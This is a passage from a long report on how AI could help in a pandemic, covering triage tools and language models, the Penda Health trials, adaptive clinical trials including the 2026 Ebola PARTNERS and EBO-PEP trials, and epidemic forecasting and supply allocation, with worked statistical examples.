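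The 52 percent rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would miss an emergency. But the reply does not remove the concern about played-down symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the asthma and diabetes cases on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in half of the 32 answers, and its answers varied more when the case included a minimizing remark. Patients and their relatives often make such remarks, and they have more reason to in an epidemic of a stigmatized disease.

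Tests with real patients are scarcer and involve older technology. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies in a search up to November 2025. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules, not machine learning or language models.

| Tool | People compared | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
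| Finnish web checker, walk-in clinics | 877 | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canadian waiting-room tablet, clinics and emergency departments | 581 | 2% | 27% of emergency patients |
| Dutch phone app, out-of-hours clinic | 126 | 11% | 8% |
| US COVID-19 self-triage tool | 16 who went to an emergency department | 12.5% | Not reported |

The rates are not directly comparable, because each study defined a mistake differently. The Canadian researchers, for example, counted under-triage only when it could have caused harm. None of the four studies measured actual harm to patients.

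The US tool is the closest to pandemic use. It served nine primary care practices, and during the COVID-19 surge it shortened the time people took to reach the right care. It picked out 14 of the 16 users who went to an emergency department within two days. But 53 percent of the people it told to seek emergency care did not go.

### Language models in emergency departments and clinics

The largest tests of language models for emergency triage use old patient records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' urgency ratings with those physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the physicians 61.7 percent of the time. Agreement is a limited standard because even trained nurses misclassify a substantial minority of patients, and a model that correctly disagreed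 with a physician would be marked wrong.

*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier task, in which GPT-5-mini read the notes on two children and picked the sicker one. Across 228,104 visits, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better when the difference between the children was larger, but staff need help with the close calls. Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies and may do better. Still, this evidence comes from past data. The prospective study with emergency patients in the table above used a rule-based prototype, which caught all ten emergencies but directed many other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, judges that human clinicians still have the advantage in real-world triage (Ranji, in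 *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

The strongest evidence on language models in care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can still disagree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits. Independent physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Of the patients those clinicians saw, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of patients seen without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

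In a later randomized trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably differ because the two groups saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths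 or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

For a surge, the practical findings matter as much as the main result. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool, and the model cost about four cents per patient. Clinicians with the tool also recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, so it did not test triage. The tool also ran on GPT-4o, which is now old. Penda chose that model over slower reasoning models because busy clinicians can't use advice that arrives late.

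### Who gets the bed

CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* summarizes an article in which the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that agencies cannot ethically use today's industry-driven AI in public health. They expect it to do the most harm to groups such as racial minorities, homeless people, rural residents and people with disabilities, because its training data reflect unequal access to care.

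Triage studies have done little to show whether AI is equally accurate for different groups of patients. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found compared accuracy between groups, though three had recorded patients' age and sex. The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race or gender. But it changed only how a written case described the patient, and real patients also differ in how they describe pain, which language they use and whether they have seen a doctor before.

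Hospitals also disagree about what to do with a score. While beds are available, a high risk of death moves a patient up the list. When intensive care is full, a hospital that wants to save the most lives may do the reverse and give the last ventilator to the patient who is more likely to survive. A mortality score doesn't exactly fit either use, because it predicts who will die under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know how much the bed would improve each patient's chances.

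Critics of ranking by survival object that it penalizes people who are already disadvantaged. The 4C score counts other illnesses, which are more common among the poor, and PRIEST counts how active a patient normally is, which makes a disabled person in stable health look less likely to survive. Defenders reply that these facts predict death and that ignoring them would lead to more deaths. They add that without a score, exhausted doctors decide case by case, without a rule that anyone can check.

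A hospital could partly satisfy both sides. It could use the full score to decide whom to admit and watch closely, since a high score there leads to more care. To ration ventilators, it could use only signs of the present illness, such as blood oxygen and breathing rate, and draw lots between patients with similar scores. The ventilator predictions would be somewhat less accurate, but a disability would no longer count directly against a patient.

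When groups of patients have different risks, no choice of thresholds can treat them equally in every way. Suppose the first and last rows of the table of 100 patients describe two districts. The tool has the same error rates in both, yet half of the flagged patients are severely ill in one district and 86 percent are in the other. To make those percentages equal, the hospital would need different thresholds, and it would then miss a larger share of severe cases in one district than in the other. Officials have to choose between equally reliable flags and equal shares of missed cases, and they can debate this more calmly before an outbreak than during one.

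### What has to be ready beforehand

Hospitals would need to test any tool on the new disease within days, and the main obstacle is the wait for patients' outcomes. The 4C developers included only patients admitted at least four weeks before the final data extraction. Infections that double every five days grow almost fiftyfold in four weeks. A quick test has to use an outcome that appears sooner, such as needing oxygen within 48 hours, and researchers can check deaths later.

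Getting enough patients is easier. With 100 severe cases, a measured sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. With 16, as in the study of the US self-triage tool, the plausible range was 62 to 98 percent. If one patient in five is severe, reaching 100 severe cases takes 500 patients, or ten from each of 50 hospitals. No single hospital would have enough in the first week, so the hospitals need a shared data form, a common definition of severe illness and ethical approval before the outbreak starts. They could begin with a score they already use, such as NEWS2, and recalibrate it every week as results come in.

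Staff also need to be able to overrule the tool, but Penda's experience shows that an override does not guarantee safety. An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the panel considered 72 percent of their decisions unjustified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that staff followed harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates. Hospitals could ask for a one-line reason with each override and follow up those patients to see whether the staff or the tool had been right.

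Alerts must also be rare enough that staff read them. Penda had to relax its thresholds after early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians had no time to fill. Even then, 45 percent of visits initially triggered a red alert, and the share fell to 35 percent as clinicians learned what triggered them. Staff on a ward in a surge could not handle that many interruptions.

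The hospital has to be able to work without the tool. AI Consult runs inside a cloud-hosted record system, and Uganda's servers sometimes went down even during a small Ebola outbreak. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning may lose the skills they would need during an outage. The 4C score needs two laboratory results, which may be delayed when the laboratory is overloaded. PRIEST needs none, so a nurse with a thermometer, a pulse oximeter, a blood pressure cuff and a printed sheet can still work it out when the network fails.

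## Can AI make clinical trials faster and more conclusive?

Triage determines who gets a bed, but doctors also need to know which drugs to give those patients. A good trial can show this within three months, as one did in Britain in 2020 because it had a simple design and thousands of patients. Since then, AI has helped hospitals find eligible patients faster, and it may save days of paperwork. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, most of the wait for a result came from enrolling patients in a dangerous place, which AI could have done little to speed up.

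### Why most COVID-19 trials gave no answer

The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Within 28 days, 22.9 percent of the 2,104 patients given dexamethasone with usual care had died, compared with 25.7 percent of the 4,321 given usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, the drug reduced deaths from 41.4 to 29.3 percent. Patients who needed no oxygen did slightly worse with the drug, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors had disagreed for months about whether to use steroids, and without the trial they might have given them to the wrong patients or to nobody.

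Few other trials produced conclusive results. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed COVID-19 treatment trials with nearly 2,900 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). Only about 5 percent of the arms were both randomized and large enough to inform practice.

The arithmetic shows why size matters. Suppose a drug lowers mortality from 25 to 20 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive. The number of patients they need in each arm is

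n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. Here n is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 patients per arm. If the drug saves half as many lives, lowering mortality only to 22.5 percent, the trial needs about 4,500 per arm.

A trial with 100 patients per arm has only a 13 percent chance of detecting the fall from 25 to 20 percent. When it does detect the fall, its estimate is more than twice the true effect, because only a gap of more than 11 points is statistically significant at that size. Eleven such trials together enroll enough patients for one reliable answer, but their results can be combined only if they test the same drug and measure the same outcome.

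### How a platform trial adapts

In a platform trial, researchers can test new drugs without setting up a new trial for each one. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive-care units, had been testing treatments for severe pneumonia since 2016, and its planners had prepared for a pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, they added new treatments to a trial that already had hospitals, staff and a protocol.

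REMAP-CAP groups its treatments into domains, such as steroids or drugs that calm the immune system. When a patient enters, a computer checks which domains suit them and randomly picks one option in each, which may be no drug. At regular intervals, statisticians update the probability that each option is the best in its domain. The trial uses these probabilities to set the odds that new patients get each option, a method called response-adaptive randomization. If 20 of 50 patients have died on option A and 13 of 50 on option B, the probability that B is better is about 93 percent, so most new patients would get B. Once an option's probability passes a threshold fixed in advance, usually 99 percent, the investigators report the result, and the option can become part of usual care.

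REMAP-CAP reached that point with two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab. About 27 percent of critically ill patients who received either drug died in hospital, compared with 36 percent of those who received neither. The investigators stopped the trial's steroid domain before it reached that point, in June 2020, after RECOVERY's announcement. At the time, their own data showed a 93 percent probability of benefit for one dosing plan and 80 percent for the other.

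Changing the odds of assignment as results come in gives more patients inside the trial the treatment that looks better, but it can delay the answer. If 1,000 patients split 800 to 200 instead of evenly, the comparison is only as precise as an even trial of 640. Early results can also favor the wrong drug by chance. And if care improves during the trial, the drug that later patients mostly receive will look better than it is unless the analysis compares patients who joined at the same time. In a large epidemic, far more patients are outside the trial than inside it, which is an argument for even odds and a faster result.

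*PARTNERS Platform Adaptive Randomised Trial for NEw and Repurposed Filovirus treatmentS* (2026), the core protocol signed by Placide Mbala, Pauline Byakika and other lead investigators, describes the design of the main Ebola treatment trial of 2026. A computer makes a separate 50:50 draw for each drug, so a patient may receive both drugs, either one or neither. With 1,000 patients, the trial can compare 500 people who received a drug with 500 who did not, and do this for each drug. Splitting the same patients into three arms would leave about 333 in each. The design works less well if one drug changes the effect of the other.

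An independent committee reviews the results after every 100 patients. Repeated looks raise the risk of a false positive. If a trial with ten looks stops at the first p-value below the usual 5 percent threshold, a useless drug will appear effective about 19 percent of the time. Mbala and colleagues therefore advise stopping early only if the benefit is at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 400 looks.

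These methods don't require AI. In 1933, William Thompson proposed adjusting patients' odds of receiving each treatment as evidence accumulated, and trial statisticians have used interim analyses and combined drug comparisons for decades. AI's new role is in the tasks around the statistics, such as reading medical records, predicting individual patients' outcomes and checking documents.

### Finding the patients

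Most trials accept only patients who meet a long list of criteria, and research nurses search records by hand to find them. TrialGPT, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health described in 2024, uses a language model to match patients to trials. It narrows a large collection of trials to those that might fit a patient, checks the patient against each criterion, and ranks the trials. In tests on 183 synthetic patients, it kept over 90 percent of the relevant trials while discarding more than 94 percent of the collection. Its judgments on single criteria were right 87 percent of the time, and it cut clinicians' screening time by about 43 percent.

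Better evidence comes from a randomized trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, published in *JAMA* in 2025. For half of the 4,476 patients being screened for a heart failure study, staff searched the records themselves. For the other half, a language model searched first and staff checked its findings. Over the same period, staff using the model found 20.4 percent of their patients eligible and enrolled 35, while staff working alone found 12.7 percent eligible and enrolled 19. This is a prospective trial, the second-highest evidence grade, and the gain is large. But in both groups, more than nine in ten eligible patients did not enroll, and a faster search does not solve that problem.

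AI screening tools would probably help less in an epidemic, because a well-designed emergency trial has few eligibility criteria. PARTNERS requires a positive test, admission for treatment, no medical reason to exclude the patient and no earlier enrollment, all of which a nurse can check at the bedside. The tools would help more with trials of treatments for specific groups of patients, such as those with kidney failure, or with finding infected people at home.

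### Opening sites where the virus will be

A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, so its speed depends on how much virus is around. If 30,000 volunteers live where 0.25 percent of people fall ill each month, the trial records about 75 cases a month. Where the rate is twice as high, it gathers the same number of cases in half the time. (Both figures ignore the cases that the vaccine prevents.)

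Johnson & Johnson used forecasts from DELPHI, a model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to help choose sites for its COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2020. That December, the company cut the trial's planned size from 60,000 to about 40,000 participants because infections were so common. It is unclear how much the forecasts contributed to this, since cases were surging in many countries and no comparison trial chose its sites without DELPHI. DELPHI is also largely a classic epidemic model, fitted to data with machine learning.

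### Getting an answer from fewer patients

Trials need many patients partly because patients differ before treatment starts. If researchers can predict which patients are likely to die without the drug, they can compare patients at similar risk and see the drug's effect more clearly. The number of patients needed falls by roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

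Mbala and colleagues give an example of a trial with 120 patients, half of whom receive an antibody. The antibody lowers mortality from 30 to 10 percent among patients with a better outlook, and from 90 to 70 percent among those with a worse outlook. Overall, mortality falls from 60 to 40 percent. Comparing everyone who received the antibody with everyone who didn't gives a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 trials. Comparing patients only within each outlook group gives a p-value of about 0.005. Knowing a patient's group explains 37.5 percent of the variation in who dies, so the trial needs about 37 percent fewer patients for the same precision.

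In this example, the amount of virus in the blood separates the two groups, and the laboratory measures it anyway, so a machine-learned prognostic score would have to improve on that measurement. If the score raised the share of variation in outcomes explained from 37.5 to 45 percent, the trial would need a further 12 percent fewer patients. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn, but for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, not for deaths.

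Randomization makes this use of AI fairly safe. A poor score wastes effort but does not favor either group, because they still differ only by chance. Some developers want to replace part of the control group with simulated patients, which removes that protection. If a model is trained on last month's patients, any improvement in care since then will look like an effect of the drug. Simulated controls are least reliable early in an epidemic, when researchers would most like to use them, because care is changing quickly and there are few records to train on.

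### Writing, cleaning and reviewing

Language models can draft a protocol quickly. *From RAGs to riches* found that an off-the-shelf model's drafts used the right terms and covered the right topics but were weak on clinical reasoning and references. Giving the model access to relevant documents helped.

Checking trial documents may be a better use of AI. The PARTNERS core protocol requires staff to record serious medical events that Ebola did not cause, but according to a later passage, such events "will not(?) be reported". The question mark looks like a drafting query left in the signed version. It is a small slip in a careful document written under pressure, and a language model asked to look for contradictions should find it in minutes.

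In data cleaning, staff look for missing, impossible or inconsistent entries. In a small test that the company Octozi ran on its own AI assistant, ten experienced reviewers got through about six times as much data with the assistant as without it and made far fewer errors. Emergency trials have less data to clean, though. Mbala and colleagues, for example, use a single follow-up form and treat a missing sample as acceptable. Staff photograph bedside papers and then destroy the originals to avoid carrying the virus out, so software that reads handwriting from photographs could save them some retyping.

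Regulators are also using AI. In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa to summarize and compare documents. Within weeks, some employees told CNN that it had invented studies. Emergency reviews are already short. The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the manufacturers applied, so even a perfect assistant could have saved at most part of that time.

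### The Ebola treatment trials of 2026

No drug is approved for the Bundibugyo virus. There have been more than 40 known outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses, but only one earlier trial led to approved treatments, and those work against a different species.

Reuters' *WHO identifies Ebola treatments, vaccines be tested in trials amid outbreak* (2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 WHO recommended three treatments as priorities: MBP134, a mixture of two antibodies from Mapp Biopharmaceutical; maftivimab, an antibody from Regeneron; and remdesivir, Gilead's antiviral drug. WHO's advisers wanted doctors to use them only in clinical trials, so that every treated patient would add to the evidence.

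PARTNERS enrolled its first patient on 2 July, 48 days after the Congolese authorities declared the outbreak. It started quickly because it had been prepared in advance. WHO's ethics committee had approved the trial in December 2023, according to ISRCTN's *PARTNERS trial* (2024), its entry in a public registry, so the investigators needed to add only annexes for the new virus and the two countries. They had done the same for Marburg virus in Rwanda in 2024 and were enrolling within three weeks, but that outbreak ended quickly and the registry lists a final enrollment of five. Because an outbreak can end before a trial has an answer, the investigators can pause a comparison and resume it in the next outbreak without looking at the results.

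PARTNERS opened with MBP134 and remdesivir but without Regeneron's antibody, maftivimab. Regeneron had said supplies were already in the DRC, according to Arise News' *WHO prioritises experimental Ebola vaccines, treatments as DR Congo outbreak continues*. HEJNU's *Scientists prioritize experimental therapies for Bundibugyo Ebola trials* reports that experts met the company on 26 May to clarify the preclinical evidence and the dose. Those questions may have kept maftivimab out. Testing two antibodies at once would also have divided the patients further. The registry entry, last updated on 31 July, did not list maftivimab.

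A second trial, EBO-PEP, tests whether Gilead's pill obeldesivir can protect people who have just been exposed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) reports that the first participant enrolled on 16 July. Participants must have had direct contact with a confirmed case in the past five days and have no symptoms, according to CIDRAP's *Gilead launches Ebola antiviral trial in DR Congo as cases near 2,000*. Half receive a placebo, and staff check everyone daily for 21 days.

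The target of nearly 1,000 participants is enough only if infection is common among them. If 10 percent of untreated contacts fall ill and the pill halves that, the trial needs about 430 people per arm. If only 5 percent fall ill and the pill again halves that, it needs about 900 per arm.

Neither trial had reported results by early December. More than 1,000 patients had joined PARTNERS and more than 800 contacts had joined EBO-PEP, according to Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026). Independent monitors were due to review both sets of data, and results could come before Christmas.

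The same article gives an early death rate of 21 percent among PARTNERS participants, against about 50 percent in the whole epidemic. This comparison does not show that the drugs work, because everyone in the trial reached a treatment center alive and received good supportive care, while many other patients died at home. About a quarter of participants also received neither drug. Only the difference between the randomized groups can show whether the drugs work, and the monitors are keeping that confidential.

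The low death rate may make the answer harder to reach. Mbala and colleagues calculated that if half of untreated patients died, a trial of about 520 patients would have more than 90 percent power, under a strict 1 percent threshold, to detect a one-third cut in mortality. If only 21 percent of untreated patients die, the trial would need about 1,700 patients to meet the same standard. The steering committee can raise the enrollment target without seeing which drug is working better, and adjusting for the amount of virus in the blood will recover some of the lost power.

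### Where the time went

The published dates make it possible to divide up the wait for PARTNERS results:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | What AI could have shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drugs | 15–28 May | 13 | Searching and summarizing earlier studies |
| Writing annexes and getting Congolese approval | 28 May–15 June | 18 | Drafting, translation and consistency checks |
| Preparing the first site | 15 June–2 July | 17 | Very little |
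| Enrolling 1,000 patients | 2 July–30 November | About 150 | Perhaps the choice of new sites |
| Follow-up and review | From 30 November | At least 21 | Data checks, but not the 28-day follow-up |

The trial's core protocol does not mention AI, and the published progress reports do not credit it with any of the work. The consent forms for Congolese patients are dated 9 June, and the Congolese regulator approved the trial six days later, so writing took at most 12 of the 18 days in the second row. Some of that time went to discussion between WHO, two governments and several institutes. Even if AI had saved all 12 days, the result would have come about 5 percent sooner. But at the recent pace of 69 new confirmed cases a day, doctors would have the answer before more than 800 additional patients fell ill.

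Enrollment took about two-thirds of the time. PARTNERS enrolled roughly one in ten people with confirmed Ebola during those five months. If it had enrolled twice that share, it would have reached 1,000 patients by about 10 September, some 80 days sooner.

Security was one reason it did not. The trial began at one center, whose location WHO kept secret. In the week before it opened, attackers had set fire to another treatment center after a dispute over a burial, and two people died, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Antiviral Trial Begins at Secret Facility Amid Attacks on Treatment Centres*. ABC News' *Researchers launch study on Ebola treatments as Congo outbreak worsens* (2026) reported that officials planned to expand only when it was safe. By 1 August, the trial was running at two centers. A forecast of where cases would rise could have helped rank the next sites but could not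 have made them safe.

Getting each patient's consent takes time, and the investigators shortened the process without software. Staff may ask patients with suspected Ebola for consent before the test result is back, while they are still well enough to decide. If a patient cannot consent, a relative may do so by telephone. If no relative can be reached, an independent doctor may decide where the law allows. Language models could help translate information sheets into local languages, but a native speaker would have to check every version, because a mistranslated risk would add to the rumors that patients were "guinea pigs". Channel Africa reports that these rumors eased when residents saw fewer coffins leaving the trial centers.

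EBO-PEP faced other obstacles. Some people lived too far from the center to sign up, and some participants struggled to continue after a relative died, according to ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026). By early October, 11 weeks after opening, the trial had enrolled about 250 people. The five-day limit also makes the trial depend on contact tracing, which still misses about one contact in five. Software that sorted new contacts by date of exposure could help teams reach people in time, though a simple spreadsheet would do most of the sorting.

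Gilead and the US government donated enough doses for PARTNERS, so drug supply did not delay the start of the trial. It could still delay getting a successful drug to patients. If a drug works, thousands of patients will need it at once, so manufacturers have to begin production before they know the result. As of August, nobody had committed the money for that. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat notes that vaccines, by contrast, have two international funds, CEPI and Gavi, which cover the path from development to purchase.

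## Can AI predict where cases will rise and send supplies there?

Software has a better record at deciding where to send the first shipments of drugs or masks than at most other steps of a pandemic response. In Sierra Leone, a machine-learning tool that divided free medicines among clinics raised the amount patients received by an estimated 19 percent. Epidemic forecasts are good enough for planning one to four weeks ahead, but they are least accurate when an epidemic speeds up or starts to decline, which is when planners need them most.

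### How forecasters predict an epidemic

A mechanistic model divides the population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who are infectious and people who have recovered. It then works out how many move from one group to the next each day. In the simplest version,

new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where S is the number who can still catch the disease, I the number who are infectious, N the whole population, and β the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if nobody were immune. Growth slows as S falls, so the model can produce a peak for a disease that has never had one. Modelers can also lower β to see what closing schools might do. Early in an epidemic, though, they have to guess β, and small errors compound. If they put daily growth at 15 percent when it is really 12, their forecast will be about twice too high after four weeks.

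Machine-learning models learn from past seasons which patterns in admissions, dates or neighboring states came before a rise, without modeling the biology. This suits influenza, which returns every winter, but a new virus has no past seasons of data.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of many models, often by taking the middle value, so one model's large error has little effect. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten seasons of FluSight, the flu forecasting challenge the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. No type of model won consistently, but the CDC's ensemble was among the best every year. Teams also tended to forecast better the longer they had taken part, which is a reason to fund them between emergencies.

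### How to score a forecast

A hospital ordering oxygen needs to know how bad next week could get as well as the most likely number, so forecasters submit ranges. The usual way to grade them is the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, describes as the field's de facto standard. Lower scores are better. Wider ranges score worse, and there is a further penalty if the true number falls outside the range, which grows with the size of the miss and the forecaster's stated confidence in the range.

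Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 admissions next week. One gives an 80 percent range of 80 to 120, and the other gives 40 to 160. With a single 80 percent range, the score is

(0.5 × distance from the middle estimate + 0.1 × width of the range + distance outside the range) / 1.5.

| Actual admissions | Score for 80–120 | Score for 40–160 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6 | 11 |
| 150 | 39 | 25 |

The narrow forecast scores better than a wider one in an ordinary week and much worse in a surprising one. Its average score over a season is still better unless surprises happen in more than about a quarter of weeks. A forecast can therefore have a good season average and still fail in the few weeks when a hospital runs out of beds.

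The score is also in units of admissions, so large states dominate the average. Forecasters correct for this with a relative score, which compares each model with the others and with a simple baseline, usually the assumption that next week will look like this one. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that Influpaint, a model that fills in the rest of a flu season much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture, ranked first of 36 models in 2024–25 on the absolute score but eleventh on the relative score. A year earlier it ranked 24th of 27, and its 90 percent ranges contained the true number only 72 percent of the time, so one good season is weak evidence that a model will do well in the next.

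### Google Flu Trends and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors for flu-like illness, a week or two before the CDC could publish its own figures. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and in early 2013 its estimate was about double the CDC's measurement. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and that a simple projection from the CDC's older data did better. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

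Searches depend on news coverage and changes to the search engine as well as on illness, so the link between searches and flu changed over time. Researchers now use search data only alongside official counts. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that combines the two. It ran live in all 50 US states during the 2024–25 season and detected 98 percent of outbreak onsets and 97 percent of peaks. Its value to a health department also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

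A University of Massachusetts laboratory started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, with the CDC's support, to collect forecasts from dozens of teams in one format. The forecasts of deaths were fairly good up to four weeks ahead, and the ensemble that combined them was the most consistent. By 20 weeks, errors were three to five times as large as at one week. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. Accuracy was also steadier for deaths. The Hub tried giving more weight to models that had recently done well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports that this worked for deaths but less well for cases, because the best model for cases changed from week to week.

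### Forecasts written by AI

PandemicLLM, the system from Johns Hopkins and Duke, is a language model trained to forecast hospitalizations by choosing one of five trends, from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. Its developers converted all its data into text, including descriptions of new variants, so users can add news of a variant without rebuilding the model. This ability would be valuable early in a pandemic, but the evidence that it works still comes from past data.

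Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) uses a language model to write forecasting programs. The language model drafts a program, a computer scores it on past data, and a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) tested ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. Its average weighted interval score was 26, against 29 for the official ensemble (lower is better). They also gave ERA short public descriptions of eight other models, and it wrote its own versions, six of which beat the originals.

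In the 2025–26 season, Google submitted weekly forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) before anyone knew the outcomes. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecast of the AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) ranks Google first in season-average accuracy for each. This is prospective evidence that the forecasts were accurate, but it doesn't show that they led to better decisions.

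The main gain may be in reducing the labor that forecasting requires. The CDC's current flu ensemble depends on 36 modeling groups, and few countries have even one. Software that writes competitive models could give a district health office in a poor country forecasts close to what those groups produce, if the district has data.

A new disease is harder to forecast because ERA chooses its programs by scoring them on recent weeks, and in the COVID-19 test it used the preceding six. Infections that double every five days would grow more than 300-fold while six weeks of data accumulated. Martinson and colleagues found that the system coped with the short data record for RSV, which is somewhat encouraging. But RSV is a familiar winter virus, and in the first month of a pandemic the programs would have to rely on patterns from other diseases.

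### How far ahead, and what happens at the turn

Forecasts become less accurate with each additional week of lead time. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 flu models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. Even the ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, performed worse when hospital admissions were changing fast. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports that an ensemble covering 26 European countries beat its baseline over two winters, but its forecast ranges were too narrow.

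Turning points are hard to predict because the data just before a peak look much like the data in the middle of a rise. If weekly admissions have gone from 100 to 200 to 400, the next number may be 800 or 350. That depends on factors such as how many people are already immune, which the admissions data often don't include.

The last US flu season shows how wide a forecast's range must be to reflect its uncertainty. Admissions per person peaked in the week ending 27 December 2025. Even after that peak, in mid-January, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) gave a likely range of 7,800 to 43,400 admissions for the last week of the month. A hospital network would have had to prepare for both ends of that range, which differ by a factor of more than five. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives a range of 8,300 to 34,400 for late November 2026.

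Forecasters can offer only a rough outlook months ahead. In August 2025, the CDC expected the winter's combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV hospital admissions to be within 20 percent of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* shows that it was, at 16.6 admissions per 100,000 people against 19.5. But the COVID-19 peak, which the CDC had expected to be similar or higher, was less than half the previous winter's. A hospital could have used the outlook to plan beds, but not to decide how much COVID-19 medicine to buy.

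A national forecast of Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have been easy to make but not very useful. Daily cases have been roughly steady since August, so predicting no change would have been fairly accurate. Responders needed to know which health zone would be affected next, and a forecast for one zone depends on a handful of cases and on journeys that nobody records.

### From a forecast to a shipment

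A forecast of cases becomes an estimate of need when planners multiply it by the share of patients who will require an item and the amount each will use. They then subtract what each district already has, including goods on the way. Finally, they choose the shipments that make the expected shortage as small as possible:

minimize the sum over districts of E[max(D − s − a, 0)], with total shipments no larger than the central supply.

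Here D is a district's uncertain need, s is its stock, a is its shipment, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In practice, the next item goes to the district where it is most likely to be used.

Suppose a ministry has 320 treatment courses for three districts. The forecast gives each district three equally likely levels of need over the next two weeks:

| District | People | Courses required (low, middle, high) | In stock | Shortfall before any shipment |
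|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500,000 | 200, 240, 280 | 160 | 40, 80, 120 |
| Mining district | 200,000 | 150, 250, 400 | 50 | 100, 200, 350 |
| Border district | 300,000 | 60, 80, 100 | 40 | 20, 40, 60 |

The ministry could divide the courses by population, by forecast need, or by forecast need after counting stock:

| Rule | City | Mining district | Border district | Expected shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
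| Population | 160 | 64 | 96 | 153 |
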